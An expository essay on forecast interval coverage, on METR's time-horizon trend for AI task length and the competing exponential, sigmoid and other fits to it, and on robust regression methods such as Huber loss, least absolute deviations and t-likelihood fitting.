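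Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019) chose the width of the 90% intervals in their M4 competition entry by withholding recent data and testing the forecasts against it. *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* reports that overall coverage was within 0.7 percentage points of the target. The gap was 1.3 points for yearly series, 0.4 for monthly and 4.8 for hourly.

| Series | Method | Steps ahead | Nominal coverage | Actual coverage |
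|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,001 | Exponential smoothing, normal multipliers | 1 | 95% | 86.2% |
| 1,001 | Same | 6 | 95% | 71.8% |
| 1,001 | Same | 18 | 95% | 74.4% |
| 1,001 | Same | 1 to 18 | 95% | 78.2% |
| 4,004 | Exponential smoothing and ARIMA | 1 to 18 | 95% | 76.8% to 95% |
| 4,004 | FFORMA | 1 to 18 | 95% | 94.5% on average |
| 100,000 | M4 entry by Castle and colleagues | up to 48 | 90% | within 0.7 points |

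Heavy tails alone are unlikely to explain the low coverage. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos list the assumption of normal errors among the causes, but think the biggest is probably the failure to account for model uncertainty. The t example supports that ranking, since the normal 95% interval covered 95.7%. If the errors in Gardner's test were normal, coverage of 78.2% would mean that their standard deviation was about 1.6 times the assumed value.

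To widen the intervals, Gardner replaced the multiplier 1.96 with 4.47, which guarantees at least 95% coverage for any error distribution if its mean and standard deviation are known. Overall coverage rose to 96.4%, but coverage one step ahead was 98.6%, so the intervals for those forecasts were too wide. In a subset of 111 series, coverage was still only 82.7% for those with fewer than 20 observations for fitting.

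The M4 results show that forecasters can get close to the nominal level when they set interval widths using forecasts of withheld data. These results are averages, however. MOFC's *M4 competition* describes the coverage measure as the absolute difference between a method's coverage and its target, so intervals that are too wide for some series can offset intervals that are too narrow for others without the measure showing it.

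### Why the fault often grows with the horizon

In a time-series forecast, a small mistake in the model can accumulate at every step. Castle and colleagues give the formulas for a model in which each value equals a constant $\mu$ plus $\rho$ times the previous value plus a new error. The standard error $h$ steps ahead is

$$\sigma\sqrt{1 + \rho^2 + \dots + \rho^{2(h-1)}},$$

while the constant contributes $\mu(1 + \rho + \dots + \rho^{h-1})$ to the forecast. When $\rho = 1$, the model is a random walk with an average change of $\mu$ per step. The standard error then grows as $\sigma\sqrt{h}$, but a mistake in $\mu$ shifts the centre by an amount proportional to $h$. The centre therefore drifts away faster than the interval widens.

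The width can go wrong in a similar way. If the series is a random walk but the forecaster uses $\rho = 0.9$, shocks fade in the model, so its interval soon almost stops widening while the true uncertainty keeps growing. The table shows the coverage of a 95% interval for a random walk whose steps have a standard deviation of 1. In the second column, the forecaster's estimate of the average change is wrong by 0.2. In the third, the point forecast is right, but the width is calculated with $\rho = 0.9$.

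| Steps ahead | Average change wrong by 0.2 | Width assumes $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 93% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 82% |
| 25 | 83% | 63% |

Both faults barely show in one-step-ahead forecasts, which forecasters can check against the most outcomes. With 25 observations, an error of 0.2 in the average change would be typical.

Chatfield gives a real example of the width problem. Two models fitted the same series plausibly. One assumed that the series returned to a stable average, and the other assumed that shocks could shift its level permanently. The second model gave much wider intervals. The series then rose sharply, which made the wider intervals look more realistic, although an analyst might have taken their width as a sign of a poor model.

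Gardner's figures only partly fit this explanation. Coverage fell from 86.2% one step ahead to 71.8% six steps ahead, then rose to 77.2% at seven. The rise probably reflects a change in the mix of series, because the yearly series, which had the worst coverage in the 111-series subset, were forecast only six steps ahead. From nine steps onwards only monthly series remained, and their coverage showed no clear decline. One likely reason is that Gardner measured the errors at each horizon separately, so the interval widths did not depend on a formula for how uncertainty accumulates.

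## Forecasting AI capability from a straight line on a log scale

A widely discussed forecast based on an estimated growth rate comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that estimates the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is a straight line on a log scale. It extended the line to estimate that AI systems would be able to do month-long tasks (167 working hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. METR has since measured enough newer systems to compare with the line.

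### How METR estimates a time horizon

An AI system's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. Length is measured by the time a skilled person needs, so the horizon reflects task difficulty rather than how long the AI system works. Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, take a person a few seconds, and the longest take about 30 hours.

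The method has two stages. The first fits a logistic curve to each AI system's successes and failures:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\log h - \log t).$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the system completes a task of length $t$, $h$ is its horizon, and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the right-hand side is zero and $p$ is one half. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.86. A system with a horizon of 50 minutes would then complete 80% of 10-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

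The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that differ a great deal. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, and failed every time on another third.

The second stage fits a straight line by least squares to the logarithms of the horizons:

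$$\log_2 h = a + b \times \text{release date}.$$

The doubling time is $1/b$. The line's $R^2$ was 0.98, but a high $R^2$ is only weak evidence that a straight line is the right shape, and no evidence that the trend will continue. Kwa and colleagues called the extrapolation naive and warned that the growth rate could change, that it might already have risen in 2024, and that the trend might not hold for real work.

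"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" argues that its forecast would hold even if the measured time horizons were far off. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, so at seven months per doubling it shifts every forecast date by about 23 months. An error in the doubling time matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. Going from a 50-minute horizon to a 167-hour one takes 7.6 doublings, which is about four and a half years at seven months per doubling but only 2.3 years at 3.6 months.

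### A sigmoid through the same points

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted METR's horizons for 15 leading systems with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling. The fitted curve's inflection point, after which the horizon gains fewer minutes each month, was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27 square minutes, against 340 for METR's exponential, or typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes.

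Much of the sigmoid's advantage comes from the choice of scale. METR fitted its line by minimising squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, whereas Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid by minimising squared errors in minutes and then compared both curves in minutes. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. An exponential fitted in minutes would have scored at least as well as METR's, because it would have had the smallest squared error in minutes of any exponential.

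The choice of scale also affects how much each point influences the fit. METR originally estimated a horizon of 5.4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A curve that is 20% too low for both models misses GPT-4 by about 1 minute and GPT-5 by about 28. A least-squares fit in minutes counts the GPT-5 error about 650 times as much as the GPT-4 error, while a least-squares fit to the logarithms counts them equally.

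A curve fitted to time horizons in minutes, rather than to their logarithms, depends almost entirely on the latest systems. A sigmoid with an inflection point on 6 June 2025 that roughly follows METR's horizons for 2025 levels off at about three and a half hours. It gives GPT-4 a horizon of well under a minute, less than a tenth of METR's estimate, but this error counts no more in the fit than a 5-minute error for GPT-5 would.

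Least squares suits measurements that are about equally uncertain on the scale being fitted. On a log scale, that means uncertain by a similar percentage rather than a similar number of minutes. METR's 95% confidence intervals for the time horizon ran from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and from 68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5. The upper end is about four times the lower in both cases, which favours the log scale. A fit in minutes relies most on the longest horizons, which METR knows least precisely in minutes.

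None of this rules out a ceiling, since a sigmoid on a log scale is just a straight line that eventually flattens. METR's objection is that its data show no slowdown, and that small changes in data from the early part of a sigmoid can produce wildly different ceilings. The formula for a sigmoid's percentage growth rate shows why:

$$\text{growth rate} = k\left(1 - \frac{h}{C}\right),$$

where $k$ is the early growth rate and $C$ is the ceiling. If growth has slowed by 10%, the ceiling is ten times the present horizon, and if it has slowed by 5%, the ceiling is twenty times the present horizon. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 ran from 129 to 211 days, far too wide to tell those two cases apart.

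Ge and colleagues have a better argument than the fit. They suggest that capability is roughly the product of two technologies, the base language model and its training in step-by-step reasoning, and that each follows its own sigmoid. A new technology can drive growth as an older one levels off, so past growth looks exponential even though every component has a ceiling. On this view, the exponential trend continues only if there are further breakthroughs, and they say that only knowledge of the field can settle whether there will be. They present a plateau as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast.

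### Four trends that fit about equally well

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, jointly estimated task difficulty, AI systems' ability and the trend in that ability. Ability is on a log scale, so a straight line means exponential growth in the horizon. Moss tried four shapes for the trend and found that they predicted left-out results about equally well. The table gives the average predicted dates, with 95% intervals, for the 50% horizon to reach one month and 125 years. The longer threshold comes up in forecasts of fully automated programming.

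| Trend in ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 to Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 to Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Each interval is calculated as if its curve had the right shape. The straight line's interval for 125 years begins in June 2031, a year and a half after the quadratic's average date. A forecaster who reported only the straight line's interval would leave out the uncertainty about which shape is right. Including it would require weighing the shapes against one another.

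Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the main analysis left out the earliest systems, going back to 2019, and that most of the shapes would probably fit those badly. Kwa expected a straight line or a slightly upward-bending power law to fit best over the whole period. When Moss added the older data, the four shapes still scored about equally well, but a kink appeared that no single smooth trend followed closely.

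### Faults in the logistic curves

METR fits its trend line to horizons as if they were measurements, but each one is an estimate from a logistic curve that may be misspecified. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had affected its published horizons. The mistake was in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted coefficients from becoming extreme. The same month, Alexander Barry examined the modelling assumptions in a METR research note. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that Barry found that curves with the same slope $\beta$ for every AI system predicted held-out results better than METR's curves, which have a separate slope for each system.

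Nguyen and Fithian kept the shared steepness but questioned the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI system rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person takes. They estimated the shape of that relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where a task that takes a person ten times as long is hardly more difficult for an AI system. Their curves predicted held-out tasks better than Barry's on all 12 measures they tried.

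Where difficulty barely rises with task length, a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's chart. The correction matters mainly for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

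Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. Their estimates of underlying ability, once rescaled, matched METR's horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where its units of minutes are misleading.

The shape of the logistic curve matters more at higher success rates. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and at 50% success this variation roughly cancels out. At 80%, the harder tasks lower the success rate more than the easier ones raise it, so the horizon depends on how much difficulty varies. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 42 minutes. Moss's model gave about 5 minutes for a task chosen at random and about 110 minutes for a task of typical difficulty.

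Moss first concluded that METR, by ignoring this variation, overstated 80% horizons about tenfold. Kwa and a statistician who works with METR replied that the slopes of METR's curves account for the variation, and Moss accepted that METR's figure was not a horizon for a typical task. The statistician's own model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent systems. Because these estimates differ so much, the 80% horizon is a much less reliable basis for a forecast than the 50% horizon.

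### How the forecasts did

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public systems had reached horizons of up to 27 hours.

The 2025 line starts at about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. It doubles every seven months, so after three doublings it reaches about 6.6 hours on 20 November 2026. By then the sigmoid would have flattened at its ceiling of about 3.5 hours. The reported horizon of 27 hours was four times the line's forecast and about eight times the sigmoid's. The line would not have reached 27 hours until early 2028.

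However, the 27-hour figure comes from a different set of tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. A fairer test is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR measured it on Time Horizon 1.1, a revision of the original tasks that raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon by only 7%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. For that date, the seven-month line implied about 2.6 hours and the sigmoid about 3, both below the interval.

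A straight line can still give very different forecasts depending on the start date of the data it is fitted to. When METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1 in January, it estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on these tasks. The table shows each trend extended from that point, alongside the earlier forecasts.

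| Basis of the forecast | Doubling time | Horizon on 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 line, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7 months | 6.6 hours |
| Sigmoid | Levels off | About 3.5 hours |
| Trend since 2019, from Claude Opus 4.5 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Trend since 2023, from Claude Opus 4.5 | 131 days | 36 hours |
| Trend since 2024, from Claude Opus 4.5 | 89 days | 90 hours |
| METR's result on new tasks | 3.6 months | Up to 27 hours |

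The three forecasts that start from Claude Opus 4.5 all assume exponential growth, yet the highest is almost five times the lowest. Choosing the trend's start date in effect means choosing a functional form, because it determines whether the growth rate is treated as constant since 2019 or as having changed. The starting horizon is also uncertain, and its 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes gives a range of 10 to 43 hours for the lowest forecast and 48 to 205 hours for the highest. The result of 27 hours is compatible with the two slower trends and well below the fastest, but this is a weak test because the tasks changed.

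Forecasters who used judgement had the same difficulty. In January 2026 Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% range of 15 to 40 hours. By March Cotra was working at METR and considered this much too low, guessing more than 100 hours on tasks like METR's, if anyone could still measure the horizon. The November figure is close to the January forecast, but it doesn't show that the March guess was wrong. The old tasks could not have shown which forecast was right either, because METR regards measurements above 16 hours on them as unreliable.

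The growth rate was easier to forecast than the level. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post from early 2026, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months, which matches METR's November estimate. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027.

### Errors that shift the line and errors that tilt it

If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the line on a log scale moves up but its slope stays the same. Many errors in measuring human time are roughly of this kind. In one of Kwa and colleagues' experiments, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix software problems as the code's regular maintainers. Using the maintainers' times would make the horizons much shorter, but would not change the doubling time if the ratio were the same for tasks of every length.

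In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend to allow for error in the human task times. An error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the long tasks would seem shorter than they are, and the horizons of recent AI systems would be too low compared with those of older ones. This would flatten the line and make growth look slower than it was.

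Changing the tasks can also change the line's slope. Time Horizon 1.1 lowered one GPT-4 version's horizon by 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Over three years, the horizon would grow about 100-fold at the first rate and about 330-fold at the second. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two trends do not measure exactly the same thing. Human completion times are also least certain for the longest tasks, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

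The change of tasks does not explain the faster growth, because the doubling time since 2024 on the original tasks was already 109 days, or 3.6 months, the same as METR's later figure. The seven-month line failed mainly because it assumed a constant growth rate since 2019, which was the wrong functional form. The sigmoid's forecast was too low by even more, because it predicted slowing growth when growth was speeding up. These failures do not show whether the trend is now a steeper straight line or a curve that is still bending upwards, and a sigmoid with a much higher ceiling remains possible.

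A separate measurement question is whether the trend applies to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap, even one this large, would shift the line without changing its slope. Naam also reports that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. Slower growth is a more serious objection, but the evidence covers only four months at one company. Kwa and colleagues had found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate.

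Forecasts of when AI will reach a one-month horizon assume that the trend in ability will continue and that difficulty will keep rising with human time beyond the longest tasks METR has used. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will rise at the same rate. Cotra points out that people can usually split a month's project into smaller pieces, which could make it little harder for a team of AI systems than a project of one or two weeks. Difficulty would then flatten out again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, and the horizon could rise sharply without any acceleration in ability.

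## Robust regression and what it protects

Robust regression limits how far a few extreme outcomes can pull the fitted line, which matters most when the errors have heavy tails. This makes the line more reliable, but every outcome still includes a new error that no fitting method can reduce. METR's seven-month line failed because the growth rate changed, and fitting the same line by another method would not have prevented that failure.

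### What the Gauss–Markov theorem promises

The Gauss–Markov theorem is the usual argument for least squares when the errors may not be normal. It assumes that the average outcome follows the line and that the errors around it are uncorrelated and have the same finite variance. Least squares then has the smallest variance of any linear unbiased estimator of the coefficients. An estimator is unbiased if it averages to the true value over repeated samples. It is linear if it is a weighted sum of the outcomes, with weights that depend only on the predictor values.

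The theorem's restriction to linear methods excludes most alternatives to least squares. A median is not linear, because which observation lies in the middle depends on the outcomes, and neither is any method that gives outliers less weight. El Khamlichi cites this restriction as a reason to look beyond least squares. A nonlinear method could do much better without contradicting the theorem, which does not apply if the variance is infinite.

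The econometrician Bruce Hansen argued in 2021 that teachers could drop the word "linear" from the Gauss-Markov theorem. Pötscher and Preinerstorfer (2022), in *A Modern Gauss-Markov Theorem?*, reply that Hansen's version still covers only linear estimators. It requires estimators to stay unbiased even if the errors are correlated or have unequal variances, and they prove that every such estimator is linear. If an estimator has to be unbiased only under the theorem's own conditions, the statement without "linear" is false in general, though it holds for normal errors, where least squares has the smallest variance of all unbiased estimators.

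### Least absolute deviations

The oldest alternative to least squares, which Roger Joseph Boscovich proposed in 1757, minimises the sum of the absolute residuals instead of the sum of their squares. If an outcome is already above the fitted line, raising it further doesn't change the fit, whereas under least squares it would keep moving the line upward at that point, without limit.

Least absolute deviations estimates the median outcome at each predictor value, while least squares estimates the average. If the errors are symmetric, both methods estimate the same line. Koenker and Bassett (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, extended the method from the median to other percentiles, two of which can serve as the ends of a prediction interval.

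### Huber's loss and the reweighting algorithm

The statistician Peter Huber proposed a compromise in 1964. The loss, which is the penalty for a residual $r$, is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones:

$$\rho(r) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 r^2 & \text{if } |r| \le k, \\ k|r| - \tfrac12 k^2 & \text{if } |r| > k. \end{cases}$$

A very large $k$ gives least squares, and a $k$ close to zero gives least absolute deviations. If most errors are normal but a given share come from an unknown symmetric distribution, Huber's loss with a suitable $k$ minimizes the worst-case large-sample variance.

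Fox and Weisberg (2018), in *Robust Regression in R*, describe how software finds the line:

1. Fit a line by least squares and calculate the residuals.
2. Estimate the spread of the errors as the median absolute residual divided by 0.6745, and set $k$ to 1.345 times this estimate.
3. Give each observation a weight of 1 if its residual is no larger than $k$, and $k/|r|$ otherwise.
4. Fit a new line by minimising the weighted sum of squared residuals.
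5. Recalculate the residuals and repeat from step 2 until the coefficients stop changing.

The divisor is 0.6745 because half of all normally distributed errors lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of zero. If the estimated spread is 2, then $k$ is 2.69, and an outcome 20 units from the line gets a weight of 0.13, which gives it the same influence on the line as an outcome 2.69 units away.

### Regression with t errors

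An analyst can also replace the normal distribution in the model with a t distribution and fit the line by maximum likelihood. The same reweighting algorithm works, with weights proportional to

$$w = \frac{\nu + 1}{\nu + (r/\tau)^2},$$

where $\nu$ is the degrees of freedom and $\tau$ is the scale of the t distribution. The pull of an observation is its weight times its residual. With $\nu = 3$, this pull is strongest at a residual of 1.7$\tau$ and only a third as strong at 10$\tau$. Under Huber's loss, an outlier keeps its maximum pull however far away it is.

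The analyst has to choose $\nu$ or estimate it. *Robust Regression with Student's T* (Ng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the options in simulations. With 21 observations, three predictors and errors with 2 degrees of freedom, fixing $\nu$ at 3 gave the most accurate coefficients, slightly more accurate than fixing it at the true value of 2. Huber regression did slightly better than estimating $\nu$ from the data.

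Estimating $\nu$ is harder when the model has many coefficients. With 210 observations and 120 coefficients, the best fixed value of $\nu$ was 7, although the true value was still 2. A model that flexible partly fits the extreme outcomes, so its residuals have lighter tails than the errors. With 100 observations and 60 coefficients, the software failed to estimate $\nu$ in about two-thirds of runs.

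### How much precision each method gains

If the errors are independent of the predictors, a single formula gives the large-sample precision of all these methods. Let $\psi$ be the derivative of the loss. The variance of the slope is then approximately $V/S_{xx}$, where

$$V = \frac{E[\psi(e)^2]}{\big(E[\psi'(e)]\big)^2}$$

and $e$ is an error. For least squares, $\psi(e) = e$ and $V$ is the error variance $\sigma^2$. For least absolute deviations, $V$ is $1/(4f(0)^2)$, where $f(0)$ is the height of the error density at the median. The method works well when many errors lie close to zero, however far away the rest are.

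A standard t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom has a variance of 3, so $V = 3$ for least squares. Its density at zero is 0.368, so $V = 1.85$ for least absolute deviations. For the t likelihood, $V = (\nu+3)/(\nu+1) = 1.5$. Least squares therefore has twice the variance of the t-likelihood fit and 1.6 times that of least absolute deviations. With normal errors, least absolute deviations has 1.57 times the variance of least squares.

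The table gives the variance of the slope relative to the best method for each kind of error.

| Errors | Least squares | Least absolute deviations | Huber, $k$ = 1.345 × spread | t likelihood, $\nu$ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.00 | 1.57 | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| t with 3 degrees of freedom | 2.00 | 1.23 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

Huber's method is within about 6% of the best in both rows, which is a good reason to use it when the error distribution is unknown. The disadvantage of least squares shrinks quickly as the tails get lighter. The variance of least squares is 1.25 times that of the correct t-likelihood fit when the errors have 5 degrees of freedom, and 1.06 times when they have 10.

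### Choosing the loss from the data

In large samples, the loss that gives the most precise estimates is minus the logarithm of the error density, but the analyst does not know that density. In *Optimal convex M-estimation via score matching*, Feng, Kao and colleagues (2024) estimate a suitable loss from the data. They fit a preliminary line, estimate the error density from its residuals, calculate the best convex loss for that density, and refit the line with it. The graph of a convex loss never bends downwards, so the software cannot get stuck at a minimum that isn't the lowest one.

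In large samples, the resulting fit is provably as precise as any convex loss allows. For Cauchy errors, the best convex loss looks much like Huber's, and the variance is about 14% larger than that of a fit that uses the true distribution, compared with 23% larger for least absolute deviations. The method also doesn't require choosing $k$. It is weakest in the tails. *Learning the score under shape constraints* (2025) points out that mistakes in estimating the density's slope have a magnified effect where the density is low, which is where the outliers are.

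### Linear regression without a finite variance

In *Optimal Linear Regression Without a Variance*, Tajdini, Scarlett and colleagues (2026) assume only that the errors average zero at every predictor value and that the average of $|\text{error}|^\alpha$ is finite for some unknown $\alpha$ between 1 and 2. Their method starts from a least absolute deviations fit. It sets the most extreme residuals to zero, uses a robust method designed for finite variance to estimate how far the line is still off, corrects the line and repeats. The data determine the cutoff for extreme residuals, so the analyst does not need to know $\alpha$.

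With a fixed number of predictors, the error in the coefficients shrinks in proportion to $n^{-(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$. Tajdini and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate under the same assumptions. Halving the error usually takes four times as much data, but it takes eight times as much if $\alpha = 1.5$ and 64 times as much if $\alpha = 1.2$.

These rates are for the worst case, in which the errors may be skewed and may depend on the predictors. If the errors are symmetric, independent of the predictors and reasonably concentrated around zero, least absolute deviations converges at the usual rate even when the errors have infinite variance.

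### Why the forecast barely improves

At the average predictor value, the variance of a forecast error is $\sigma^2(1 + 1/n)$, and a better fitting method can reduce only the $\sigma^2/n$ that comes from estimating the line. With 50 points and t errors with 3 degrees of freedom, the forecast variance is $1.02\sigma^2$ under least squares. Fitting with a t-likelihood halves the estimation variance, which lowers the forecast variance by about 1%, to $1.01\sigma^2$. If the residual standard error is $s = 2$, the 95% forecast interval would shrink from ±4.06 to ±4.04.

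The gain is larger where the line is estimated less precisely. Suppose the 50 predictor values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Halving the estimation variance lowers the forecast variance by about 4% at the ends of the range and by 18% at $x = 2$. But a forecast at $x = 2$ also relies on the relationship staying straight, which a robust fit does not ensure.

A robust fit can protect against a wildly wrong slope, like the 5.54 in the simulations by Mikosch and de Vries. A single enormous error usually causes such a slope, and Huber's method limits that error's influence unless the observation's predictor value is also extreme. This protection hardly changes the average result, but a forecaster who fits only one line has good reason to want it.

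The next outlier is just as likely as before, whichever method the forecaster uses.

### Intervals from a robust estimate of spread

The robust estimate of spread that comes with a robust fit can be well below the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the errors, and using it in place of $s$ in the interval formula then makes the intervals narrower. For t errors with 3 degrees of freedom, the median absolute residual divided by 0.6745 approaches only 0.65$\sigma$. The table shows the coverage of normal intervals around the correct line.

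| Nominal coverage | Using the standard deviation | Using the robust spread |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.7% | 88.7% |
| 99% | 97.9% | 93.9% |
| 99.9% | 98.9% | 96.6% |

With the robust spread, the 95% interval misses more than twice as many outcomes as it should, and the 99.9% interval misses about 34 times as many. The estimate describes the middle half of the errors accurately, but the normal multiplier is wrong for the rest.

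Whether to discount the outliers depends on where they came from. If they are typing mistakes and the forecaster wants to predict the correct figure, the outliers should not widen the prediction interval. If they are real outcomes, such as market crashes, similar ones will happen again and the interval has to allow for them.

A prediction interval has to account for the tail of large errors that the robust fit downweighted. A forecaster who uses the t likelihood can take the interval's multiplier from the fitted t distribution, which gives the right coverage if $\nu$ is right. El Khamlichi instead combines the residuals from the data-driven fit with an estimate of the uncertainty about the line, and takes percentiles of the result. The coverage of this interval approaches the nominal level as the sample grows, if the errors are independent of the predictors.

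### Outlying predictor values

The methods described so far weight an observation according to its residual. An observation with an extreme predictor value can pull the line so close to itself that its residual is small, and so keep its full weight. In Anscombe's dataset where ten points share the same $x$, least squares, least absolute deviations and Huber's method all put the line through the eleventh point, whether or not its outcome is a mistake.

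Fox and Weisberg give a less extreme example, a regression of the prestige of 45 occupations on income and education. Ministers had low income and high education, while railroad conductors had high income and low education. The income coefficient is 0.60 with least squares, 0.70 with Huber's method and 0.87 with least squares without those two occupations. Huber's method gives both low weights but removes only part of their influence.

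Least trimmed squares can go further. It chooses the line that minimises the sum of the smallest squared residuals, counting just over half of them and ignoring the rest. It gives an income coefficient of 0.81, which isn't necessarily closer to the truth, because ministers and conductors are real occupations and a model of prestige arguably ought to account for them.

### Skewed errors and one-sided contamination

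When the errors are skewed, their median differs from their average, and a robust line estimates a different centre from the least-squares line. The shifted exponential errors from the earlier example have an average of zero, a standard deviation of 1 and a median of −0.31, so least absolute deviations puts the line 0.31 too low for forecasting the average. Huber's method estimates a centre between the median and the average, which *Enveloped Huber Regression* (2020) calls the Huber mean. In this example it is about 0.14 below the average.

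If the errors have the same distribution at every predictor value, skewness moves the robust line up or down without changing its slope. If their spread grows with $x$, the slope changes too. For example, if the standard deviation of the exponential errors equals $x$, the slope of the median line is 0.31 lower than that of the line of averages. *Precise Asymptotics for Dense High-Dimensional Huber Regression under Heteroscedasticity* (2026) derives a related result for models with many predictors, where the Huber estimates are centred on a combination of the regression coefficients and the coefficients that determine the spread.

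A forecaster who needs the average can use a larger threshold $k$. *A Statistical Learning Assessment of Huber Regression* (2020) finds that the bias has an upper limit and may shrink as the threshold rises. *Adaptive Huber Regression* (2017) targets the average under skewed, heavy-tailed errors by adapting the threshold to the sample. But raising the threshold to reduce bias also gives outliers more influence on the fit.

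Faulty data can have the same effect as skewed errors if the faults are all on one side. Suppose 10% of outcomes are far too high and the rest have normal errors. The median of all the outcomes is then about 0.14 standard deviations above the centre of the good ones, and more data does not reduce the gap. Klooster and Nielsen (2025), in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, prove that both the median and Huber's estimator can converge to the wrong centre. An estimator that gives distant outliers zero weight, such as John Tukey's, can converge to the right one.

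They also show that the usual robust estimates of spread do not in general converge to the spread of the good data. If 10% of outcomes are far from the line, half above and half below, the median-based estimate is about 13% too high for the good outcomes and far too low for all the outcomes together.

### When the share of faulty data is unknown

The analyst rarely knows what share of the data is faulty. In 2024 the statisticians Yuetian Luo and Chao Gao showed how much wider a confidence interval must be when this share is unknown, in the simplest problem of estimating the centre of a normal distribution. With 10,000 observations, 1% of them faulty, their formulas without the constant factors give a width of about 0.02 standard deviations if the share is known and 0.8 if it is not.

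Xie, Gao and Lafferty (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination*, expected the same problem in regression but found that it disappears for individual slopes. They assume that only the outcomes are faulty and that the faults are unrelated to the predictors. If a share $\epsilon$ of the outcomes is faulty, the width of their interval is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{(1-\epsilon)\sqrt{n}},$$

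which is the best possible rate even for someone who knows $\epsilon$. With 20% of outcomes faulty, this is 25% wider than with none.

Faults unrelated to $x$ can shift the whole line up or down but cannot systematically tilt it. Subtracting one observation from another removes the intercept and leaves the slope. This helps forecasters less, because they also need the intercept, and estimating it brings back the difficult problem of finding a centre. The result also fails if the predictors are faulty, because the error in the coefficients then may not shrink to zero as the sample grows.

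### A robust fit to the wrong shape

If the average outcome follows a curve, a robust method still fits the wrong line, though a more stable one. In the $x^2$ example, least absolute deviations and Huber's method predict between 1.81 and 1.83 at $x = 2$ in large samples, which is no closer to the true average of 4 than the least squares prediction.

A robust fit can also do worse than least squares, because the points that reveal the curve may look like outliers. Suppose a series stays close to 0 for 80 periods and then rises by 1 in each of the next 20. If the rise continues, the next value will be 21. Least squares predicts 7.6. Least absolute deviations and least trimmed squares both fit the flat stretch almost exactly and predict about 0. That would be the right forecast if the last 20 values were faulty readings, but the fitting method can't distinguish faulty readings from a new trend.

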